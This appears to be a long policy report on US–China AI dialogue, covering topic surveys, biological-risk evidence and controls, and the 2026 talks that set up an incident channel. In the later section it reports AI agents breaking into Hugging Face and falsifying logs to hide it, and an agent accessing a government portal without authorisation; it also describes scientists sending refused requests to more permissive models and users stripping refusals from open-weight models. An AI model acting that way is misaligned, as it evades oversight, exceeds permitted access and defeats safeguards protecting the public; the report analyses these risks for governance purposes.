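- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

A topic can therefore rank near the top, and be worth attempting, even if most former negotiators doubt that talks on it would succeed. Suppose a biosecurity topic scores 5 for value and 2 for feasibility, while a topic such as technical vocabulary scores 3 for both. Multiplying the scores puts biosecurity ahead, 10 to 9. Kimmel may have combined his scores differently, but any method that rewards value can produce this result.

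The survey is small, and Kimmel found his respondents through professional contacts and referrals. If one of the seven former officials had scored a topic two points higher, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, which could easily change the order of topics with similar scores. The former officials were all American, so their ratings describe how US negotiators judge Beijing. The gap between the groups may also reflect who joins them. People who join Track II dialogues probably believe that talking helps, whereas the former officials have seen promising talks collapse.

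Their pessimism still deserves weight, because the question was about official talks and they are the ones who have conducted such talks. Because this group was so sceptical, its view that two topics were feasible is also more informative than the optimists' support for many.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

For *Promising Topics*, Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they collected in April 2024. The set included regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and papers describing new models. Researchers read the documents in the original languages and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two members of the team then independently graded the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. They graded overlap "strong" if most of the material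 agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement with important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

The two sides overlapped strongly on poor reliability and on users knowing too little about the AI systems they deal with. They also overlapped strongly on consulting companies and outside experts, and on using AI to improve safety. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap. The overlap on using AI for safety fits the former officials' relatively favourable view of software repair. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for tests of AI that finds and fixes software flaws, and the Chinese company Tencent described using AI to spot cyber threats.

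Dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make weapons or hack networks, received a "moderate" grade. Siddiqui and colleagues found the overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "quite strong". However, a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under the American order, the question was how much more a model would help an attacker than the internet already does.

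Those approaches can give opposite results. For example, a model might refuse to name a banned chemical but help a user solve the practical problems of producing it. That model might pass a content test but should fail a test of added capability. The two governments could therefore agree to "test for chemical risk" and then approve different models.

On cyber risk, both countries' documents mentioned AI-written malware or autonomous attacks, and the American documents also included the risk of AI improving an adversary's capabilities. Loss of control, including models that copy themselves or evade oversight, received far more attention in the United States. That makes Beijing's emphasis on human control in 2026 more notable, though the 2026 wording was much broader.

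The study is a poor guide to priorities between armed forces. Its eight categories of risk did not include autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, and it excluded international declarations. Federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Kimmel took some of his survey's topics from the study, so the two are not fully independent.

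### What joint work could give away

Even if both governments care about a risk, working on it together could help the rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined this problem by asking four questions about each area of research:

1. Could the work make the most advanced AI more capable, including in harmful ways?
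2. Could it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
3. Could it expose other secrets that matter to national security?
4. Could it give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software?

They judged verification and shared protocols to be less difficult. Verification means technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure and model evaluation looked harder. A shared computing cluster could be used to train dangerous systems as well as test them, and a rival could learn from joint evaluations how to get more out of its own models.

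Cooperation on testing is more sensitive for some tasks than for others. Two countries could compare tests for false or biased answers without revealing much, but a joint test of whether a model can attack a power grid might require one of them to explain how its grid works and where it is weak. A precise test of a model's ability to help with a weapon could also let someone who wants that ability measure their progress.

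Some forms of verification also carry risks. An inspector who visits a data center to count chips may learn how the building is protected, and a partner who helps design the checking method could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which makes a back door easier to discover.

The paper's ratings are expert judgments. None of its 22 authors listed a Chinese institution as an affiliation, and Chinese officials might judge the risks differently, for instance by considering data center inspections far more dangerous than joint evaluations. The paper did not measure the benefits of cooperation, so the areas it rated most suitable are the easier ones, not necessarily the most important.

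### Four topics compared

The ranking below is a judgment based on this evidence and the earlier record of talks. In each column, 1 is the most favourable to cooperation and 4 the least, so a 1 for military sensitivity means the fewest secrets are at stake.

| Topic | Shared interest | Military sensitivity | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | 1: both presidents endorsed the same sentence | 4: warning and launch systems are among each state's best-kept secrets | 4: outsiders cannot see what a leader's screen shows |
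| Biology | 2: neither gains if a terrorist releases a pathogen | 1: both have renounced biological weapons | 1: outsiders can test released models |
| Cyber | 3: both fear runaway AI agents, but both also use hacking against rivals | 3: a method of attack loses much of its value once the target knows it | 2: anyone can inspect a repair to open-source software, but attackers can hide |
| Autonomous weapons | 4: both are building them and neither wants tight limits | 2: armies display drones but hide their software | 3: observers can see a strike, but not who chose the target |

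Biology does best in two of the three columns. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused bioweapon requests less reliably than American models. Evaluators could establish this without access to a Chinese military laboratory. Testing whether a model would enable an attack is more sensitive, because it requires expert knowledge that governments prefer to keep secret.

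Nuclear decisions rate worst in two columns of the table, yet they are the subject of the only sentence on a specific AI risk that both sides have worded identically. The two presidents could endorse that sentence without revealing or checking anything. A rule about early-warning software would be much harder to negotiate. Bucknall and colleagues write that the Lima agreement also keeps AI out of nuclear command and control, but that claim goes well beyond the agreement's wording.

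In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A method for testing whether an AI warning system's confidence estimates are too high might be an equivalent today, because either country could share it without describing its satellites.

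Checking could be easier for biology, but getting it into an official text may be harder than the table suggests, because the three columns leave out politics. The former officials did not rate biosecurity above 50% for feasibility, and distrust over COVID-19 is one plausible reason.

### Why a valuable topic can be out of reach

The value of a topic depends on how much harm cooperation would prevent if it worked. Its feasibility depends on whether two governments that distrust each other can reach an agreement, carry it out and keep to it through a crisis. In cyber security, the same fact can increase value and reduce feasibility. For example, a serious weakness in a power grid makes a joint test more useful but also gives the grid's owner a stronger reason to hide the weakness.

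Even software repair, which the former officials considered feasible, has this difficulty. If an American model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals in both countries use, telling Beijing could help protect Chinese patients. But Chinese hackers could use the information against American hospitals that have not yet installed the repair. China would face the same risk if it told Washington about a flaw. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help, but the repairs themselves require close cooperation.

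An agreement can also fail because nobody can prove a breach. In 2015 the two governments promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of giving their companies a commercial advantage. An investigator might trace the stolen files, but proving intent is much harder, and neither government trusted the other to judge it. A promise not to develop AI "for malicious use" would have the same weakness.

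Other obstacles have little to do with the topic. When Beijing cut military contacts over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it also suspended talks on climate change. Officials may also want a meeting without wanting a result. Kimmel suggests that either side might hope to look responsible, add an achievement to a summit announcement or delay binding rules. A topic with an obvious public benefit can serve these aims well, because governments give up almost nothing by agreeing to discuss it.

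Kimmel therefore recommends a working group that starts with information sharing that requires little of either government, such as describing incidents each has seen and what it learned. On biology, each side could explain how its developers test models without sharing the dangerous questions or answers. These exchanges would not show whether either country's controls work, but neither government would have to reveal a weapon or trust the other's account of its intentions.

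## AI-enabled biological risk: the evidence, the controls and the joint expert statement

American and Chinese experts rank biological misuse near the top of their lists of AI risks, but the evidence on how much AI would help an attacker is still limited and comes mostly from American companies and researchers. The controls that might stop an attacker differ between the two countries, and several are voluntary. Biosecurity experts from both countries have agreed on a joint statement, though their governments have not.

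### Chatbots for novices, design tools for experts

The main concern about language models is that they could advise someone with little training, because they answer questions in ordinary words. A novice who wanted to grow a dangerous virus would run into many practical problems, and a chatbot could explain scientific papers and help work out why an attempt had failed.

Biological design tools are more of a concern in the hands of experts. Developers train them on biological data, such as protein structures and genetic sequences, and the tools propose new molecules with chosen properties. A scientist can use them to look for a medicine or a poison. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* (2024) argued that these tools were a more serious danger than chatbots because they could increase the harm from misuse. It urged the two governments to begin their talks with these tools, although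 most researchers thought that users would still need solid technical knowledge.

The tools have since improved. In August 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks on the Biological Weapons Convention pointed to recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Goldsmith wrote the same year, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, that design tools did not yet seem able to create pathogens dangerous at scale. These claims can both be right because a new virus may infect only bacteria.

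A biological design on a computer cannot make anyone ill until someone turns it into living material. That takes equipment, supplies and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. The non-proliferation experts interviewed by The Diplomat therefore wanted controls at the point where digital information becomes physical, such as at the companies that make DNA to order.

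### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test so far of whether chatbots help with this hands-on work. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main laboratory methods. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day. Their tasks resembled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease.

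Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other, of 77, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group.

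After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and a novice would struggle to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

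The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. At the completion rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The trial has other limits. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the tasks and simplified some of them, so a real attacker would face more obstacles than the participants did. But an attacker might work for years instead of eight weeks, use AI more skilfully than people with four hours of training, and have a newer model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial, although the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the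 funders had no authority over the design.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn ordinary students into capable virologists, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It also did not test how much design tools can help experts.

### What developers have found

Written tests give a more worrying picture than the laboratory trial. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has found that its models can outperform specialists on virology questions, even when the specialists answer only questions in their own field. Such scores are hard to interpret because, as the trial shows, a model can answer correctly without enabling a novice to carry out the work.

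Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that the company's 2025 models were clearly below the threshold at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, "we cannot make that same assurance". Anthropic had therefore released Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a wide range of biological questions. The statement means that Anthropic could not rule out the danger, which is a weaker claim than saying the danger exists.

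Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons:

- A platform serving dozens of life scientists hid its users' location to get access to Claude. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. The platform's developers later sent refused requests to another company's more permissive model.
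- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the filters blocked this work on stronger models, the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, so the filters let it through.
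- Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. One asked Claude to keep the names of the agents vague in progress reports.

Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. Anthropic does not offer its models in China or Russia, among other places, so the cases cannot be attributed to China on this evidence. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, notes that Google also reported a user who had tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon.

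Several of the cases involved state-supported research rather than the lone terrorist with a chatbot that people usually imagine. The mosquito-borne virus project was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Talks about keeping AI away from terrorists would not cover this research.

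Public evidence from China is thinner. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, reported that it could not rule out that most of the models it tested had passed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risks. This finding resembles Anthropic's later conclusion but concerned older models and relied on written tests. There is no known Chinese counterpart to the trial of novices or to Anthropic's case reports.

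### Controls in the two countries

Neither country regulates AI-enabled biological risk through a single law. An attacker might have to get past an AI model's safeguards, a DNA supplier's checks and laboratory regulations, each of which has a different legal basis.

| Control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and safeguards for models | Mostly voluntary; a California law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Binding assessments before the launch of many public AI services; guidance on the most advanced risks |
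| Synthesis screening | Tied to federal research funding; no general duty on every seller | Binding registration for purchases of listed equipment and agents; no clear general duty to screen every DNA order |
| Laboratory rules | Binding for laboratories that hold listed pathogens; further conditions on federally funded research | Binding under the Biosecurity Law of 2021, which requires approval or filing for riskier research |
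| Release of open-weight models | No general federal ban | No general ban; the binding AI rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China |

China has more binding rules for AI models, but they were not designed mainly for biology. They allow regulators to inspect training data and algorithms, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and no outside evaluator has a legal right to follow a model's training. American companies have proposed such evaluators, but US law does not require them either.

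Filters also have limits that a stricter law would not remove. Anthropic built its filter to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and the toxin research mostly passed through. Someone developing a painkiller may ask the same question as someone developing a poison, and the filter cannot distinguish between them. Anthropic concluded that the strongest biological capabilities can safely be offered only to trusted users. NTI has proposed a similar system, called managed access, for biological AI tools.

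Trusted access is difficult between rivals. An American company would have to decide whether a virologist at a Chinese university was trustworthy without inspecting the laboratory, and military researchers might work in the same building. If the company refused everyone in China, legitimate scientists there would use Chinese models or resellers, and it could no longer see what they were doing.

Synthesis screening works whichever AI model the buyer used, and even if the buyer used none. In the United States, a 2024 framework tied screening to federal research funding, so it does not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement with enforcement provisions within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline. Goldsmith complains that there are few domestic or international standards for screening harmful biological agents in commercial laboratories. He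 is right about binding standards, but many large DNA manufacturers have screened orders voluntarily for years.

Laboratory rules are the oldest and firmest of these controls. They bar unlicensed people from working with listed pathogens, but they are weaker against someone who works in secret or makes an unlisted pathogen. Each government also inspects only its own laboratories, so neither can assure the other that its rules are being followed.

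### Open-weight models

Most safeguards on AI models depend on the developer running the model. Anthropic could read suspicious requests, ban accounts and confine the bird flu researcher to weaker models, but only because every message passed through its systems. A user can run a private copy of an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

MacCarthy and Schonander describe Chinese open models as riskier than American ones, citing the evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests about bioweapons less reliably. But a skilled user can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so they are a poor measure of its risk. The model's ability to give useful help without them matters more.

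Goldsmith wants the United States to build a biological intelligence service that watches open-source communities and the dark web for signs of dangerous collaboration and can share information with China. The service could provide a warning, but often after a model had spread, and Beijing might regard American monitoring of Chinese developers as spying. Goldsmith also wants common standards for screening the private development of dangerous agents, starting among allies and then seeking China's cooperation. This seems more practical because screening would still work after a model was beyond anyone's control.

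The two governments could instead agree that developers must test models for biological abilities before publishing them, and withhold any that fail. Protection would then be only as strong as the weaker national standard. If a Chinese company withheld a model but an American company published an equally capable one, users in both countries could download the American model. A cautious developer would lose customers without making anyone much safer. Both governments therefore have a reason to seek a common standard, but each also has a reason to suspect that the other's proposal is meant to slow down its rival's companies.

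Such a rule would reduce the benefits of openness. Scientists who cannot afford a commercial service can use an open model, and outside researchers can examine it for flaws. A narrow rule covering only models that fail a biological test would preserve most of these benefits, if the two countries could agree on the test.

### From a first exchange to a Beijing meeting

Experts have discussed these questions most directly in a Track II dialogue between NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), a Beijing organization with close ties to the foreign ministry. Jaime Yassif, then NTI's vice president for biological policy, and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary general, co-chaired the dialogue.

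After a first exchange in 2024, the experts met online on January 14 and 15, 2025. They discussed oversight of dual-use research, which can serve good or harmful purposes, and obstacles to spreading good practice in DNA screening. They also looked for ways to cooperate on safeguards for AI in the life sciences and on training young biosecurity specialists, according to NTI.

The dialogue moved to Beijing in November 2025, with experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organizations. The following February, NTI and CACDA published the resulting *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). Yassif and Dai signed the same text, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua experts had written separate definitions for their glossary.

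### What the joint statement asks for

The statement addresses all seven requests to "the international community" and does not specify which government should go first. The middle column of the table is therefore an inference from what each request would involve.

| Request | Who would have to act | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make preventing the misuse of modern biology by non-state actors a shared priority | Governments | Any particular task |
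| 2. Join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those from AI, and advance practical solutions | Governments and scientists | Which body would do the assessing, and by what method |
| 3. Invest in biosecurity, including technical guardrails for AI in biology | Governments, other funders and developers | How much to spend, and what the guardrails must prevent |
| 4. Pursue mandatory screening of synthesis orders and customers | Legislators and DNA manufacturers | What to check, and who would enforce it |
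| 5. Support experts in jointly writing standards for the oversight of dual-use research | Experts, with official support | Whether governments would adopt the standards |
| 6. Develop national and international frameworks against the risks of mirror life | Governments and scientists | The legal form of the frameworks |
| 7. Keep training new biosecurity leaders through exchanges, workshops and dialogues | Universities, funders and governments | Numbers and funding |

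The request on screening has the most practical importance. Making this voluntary practice "mandatory" would prevent careless manufacturers from gaining customers by skipping the checks. NTI and CACDA also want manufacturers to screen customers, because a piece of DNA that is harmless in a vaccine laboratory may be a cause for concern if someone orders it to a rented garage. But they want the requirements "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". Each country could then keep its own list of dangerous sequences and suspicious customers, and an order that failed in one country might pass in the other.

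The statement is firmest on mirror life. Molecules such as proteins and DNA can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but scientists fear that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that it could spread without natural enemies. NTI and CACDA state that no one should ever create one. This is easier to agree on than a limit on current research, because neither country has a laboratory making mirror organisms that it would have to close.

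The request on dual-use research could become important if the experts carried it out. A common standard might specify which experiments need review by someone outside the laboratory, and officials in either country could use it without negotiating a treaty. But NTI and CACDA describe the standards only as a reference for governments, so they would not be binding by themselves.

The statement is explicitly about misuse by non-state actors and does not mention the Biological Weapons Convention, government weapons programs or military laboratories. It also omits open-weight models, although guardrails are easiest to remove from a model that has been downloaded. It does not propose a common test for AI models, a way to warn the other country of a dangerous incident, or any deadlines.

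Some of these omissions probably made the agreement possible. An organization close to the Chinese foreign ministry would be unlikely to sign a text that questioned Chinese military research, and an American organization would object to a text that questioned only American research. But because the statement covers only non-state actors, it does not address the state-supported research described by Anthropic. NTI and CACDA plan to continue the dialogue, so these subjects could still come up.

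The statement is a Track II text, so it is not placed on the five-level scale until officials take it up. By December 2026, neither government had publicly endorsed it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and Trump's AI proposal

The statement's omission of government programs matters because the treaty that covers them is weak. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and both the United States and China belong to it. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no formal system for checking compliance. Negotiations on a binding protocol to create one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Inspection would be difficult in any case, because the equipment and organisms used to make a weapon may also be used to make a vaccine, and a small laboratory is easy to hide.

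President Trump surprised many experts on September 23, 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would take the lead in enforcing the treaty and would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised the treaty's members to spend less time analysing the details and to use the political opening.

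The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the White House published no plan for the idea, and that the United States submitted no working paper on it to the treaty meetings that December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, instead spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag suspicious research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an outbreak and improve DNA screening. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The speakers avoided a question about how to make sure that AI-assisted verification worked.

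AI could plausibly help verify what a country declares about its laboratories by comparing the declarations with the country's scientific papers and equipment purchases, then flagging discrepancies for people to investigate. A discrepancy could have an innocent explanation, though, and a secret laboratory might leave no papers to compare. Both countries would also have to trust whoever built the program and chose its data, and neither would be likely to accept findings about its own laboratories from a system the other had built.

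China has long called for a legally binding protocol with verification, which might have given the two governments something to discuss. But there is no public sign that Beijing took up the AI proposal, which, according to The Trench, drew no response beyond a few commentaries.

The formal negotiations have progressed further than Trump's proposal, though slowly. A working group that the treaty's members set up in 2022 is drafting measures on compliance, transparency and scientific advice. It decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. At the August 2026 session, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, which suggests that Trump's speech had not removed Washington's doubts about a binding system.

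The United States and China also disagreed over a sentence on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. Tianjin University developed the guidelines with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American institution, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. The American delegation nevertheless proposed deleting the sentence. China replied that it had already agreed to weaken "endorse" to "acknowledge" and would go no further. If the two governments cannot easily acknowledge a voluntary code that experts from both countries helped to write, they will find it even harder to agree on a joint rule on AI and biology.

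The United States and China were not the main obstacle to the talks as a whole. CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. By late August, negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft, but any of it could lapse if they failed to agree on the rest. They scheduled the final session for December 7–11, 2026.

### Biology in the official AI talks

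American officials have come closest to putting biology on the agenda of the bilateral talks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) covers Bessent's remarks in May 2026 about keeping powerful models from non-state actors, but this and other reports of the remarks give no sign that he singled out biology. *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (TAG24) says that analysts had named AI-designed bioweapons as a concern of both leaders before that month's summit, but this was the analysts' view, not an agenda.

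Bessent was more specific in September, when he said that future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Asked about the dialogue, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called for AI that benefits everyone and for a central UN role. His reported answer did not mention biology.

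No known joint US–China text on AI mentions biological risk. Only the US side, through Bessent, described it as a possible subject, which is not enough to reach the first level of the scale. The two governments could in theory use the incident channel agreed that month to warn each other of a biological danger, but neither has publicly promised to do so.

### Suspicion, secrecy and the case for DNA screening

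COVID-19 has made it hard for the two governments to discuss biology without accusing each other. In the UN speech in which he offered a verification system, Trump said "reckless experiments overseas" had caused the pandemic. DiNanno told diplomats in Geneva that risky research was the probable cause. China rejects the theory that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan and has suggested it may have appeared earlier in the United States. The origin remains disputed, so even a modest proposal to compare laboratory safety could look to Beijing like an attempt to reopen the investigation.

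Each government also suspects the other's military. American reports on treaty compliance have questioned whether China fully ended an old weapons program and have raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military institutions. China has demanded explanations of American military biological work abroad. Evidence from AI companies could add to these suspicions. If Anthropic identified a foreign military institute to American officials, the officials might mistake what the scientists considered vaccine research for a weapons program, and the company's messages might not settle the matter.

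In NTI's September commentary, Nathan Paxton argues that the AI race itself poses a danger because suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. If the United States tried to keep China away from the most powerful AI, Chinese leaders might wonder what Washington planned to do with it and revise their view of American intentions on biological weapons. Paxton gives no evidence that this has happened, but such a misreading is likely because the same tools in both AI and biology serve peaceful and hostile purposes.

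Secrecy about tests is a more practical obstacle. An attacker could learn from a detailed result which model to use and which steps it handles well. Anthropic withheld the techniques and most of the biological agents in its cases. It also did not name the countries, partly because it could not tell what the researchers intended, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But without such details, a foreign government cannot check the company's conclusions.

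Some evidence is still safe to share. Hong and colleagues published success rates and described their trial after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had considered the risks. American and Chinese institutes could run similar trials with harmless organisms and compare the overall results, including how the measured benefit changes from one generation of models to the next. They would learn more about the danger this way than by exchanging refusal rates, and neither side would have to hand over a list of dangerous questions.

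Despite these obstacles, both countries have an interest in stopping terrorists, and cooperation may be less unpopular in the United States than political rhetoric suggests. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media, nearly 80% of registered American voters said that working with China on catastrophic threats, including bioterrorism, was in the interest of national security. However, NTI campaigns for such cooperation, and people who support it in general may oppose a particular agreement.

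Synthesis screening is the most promising place to start. Officials could compare the kinds of sequence their manufacturers must check and agree on how a supplier in Shenzhen can confirm that a customer in Boston is a real laboratory. They could also warn each other about buyers that several suppliers had refused. None of this would require a visit to a military site, access to an AI model or an agreed account of how COVID-19 began. Screening would do little about state laboratories that can make their own DNA, so the two governments could cooperate on it without first settling their suspicions about each other's military research.

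## May to October 2026: official talks resume and an incident channel is agreed

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, two years after the Geneva talks, and agreed with Xi Jinping to resume government talks on AI. By the end of September, officials had held a first session and the two governments had agreed to create an incident channel, but they had not decided how it would work.

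### From Beijing to New York

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, an American AI model, did much to prompt the push for new talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) dates the turning point to April 7, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown vulnerabilities in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Selected organizations could use Mythos to strengthen their own systems. By July, 150 organizations in 15 countries had access, but none were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing therefore had reason to worry about a model that its experts could not examine.

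The two governments described the result of the May summit differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to AI Safety in China, he ranked these "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Its spokesman spoke of developing AI and improving its governance but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

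Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place about 18 weeks after the summit. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not settled who would attend, and that Beijing would spend another month deciding which ministries to send. Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that relations over AI were also getting worse. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and Washington was debating whether Chinese companies had copied capabilities from American models. Bessent, who would later lead the American side in the talks, raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Xiao also criticised her own government for not yet setting out a public agenda and for leaving the Americans to shape the dialogue.

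Several accidents over the summer involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain them. In June another OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews. These cases may explain why the American proposal changed. In May Bessent talked about who might get hold of a powerful model, but by September he was more concerned with what an AI system might do across a border.

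On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. He presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment.

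The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal. China's Ministry of Commerce gave more detail eight days later, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. It said that He and Bessent had set up an AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade talks and had already held its first session. The first official AI session since Geneva was therefore part of a round of trade talks.

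### One agreement, two names

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published its list of results late on the evening of September 25, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own list the next day. The table compares English wording from the two lists, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

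| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
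| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording. The agreement to create a channel therefore reaches the third level of the five-level scale, a shared text, even though each government published its own version. It does not reach the fourth level because neither text names an office or specifies its duties.

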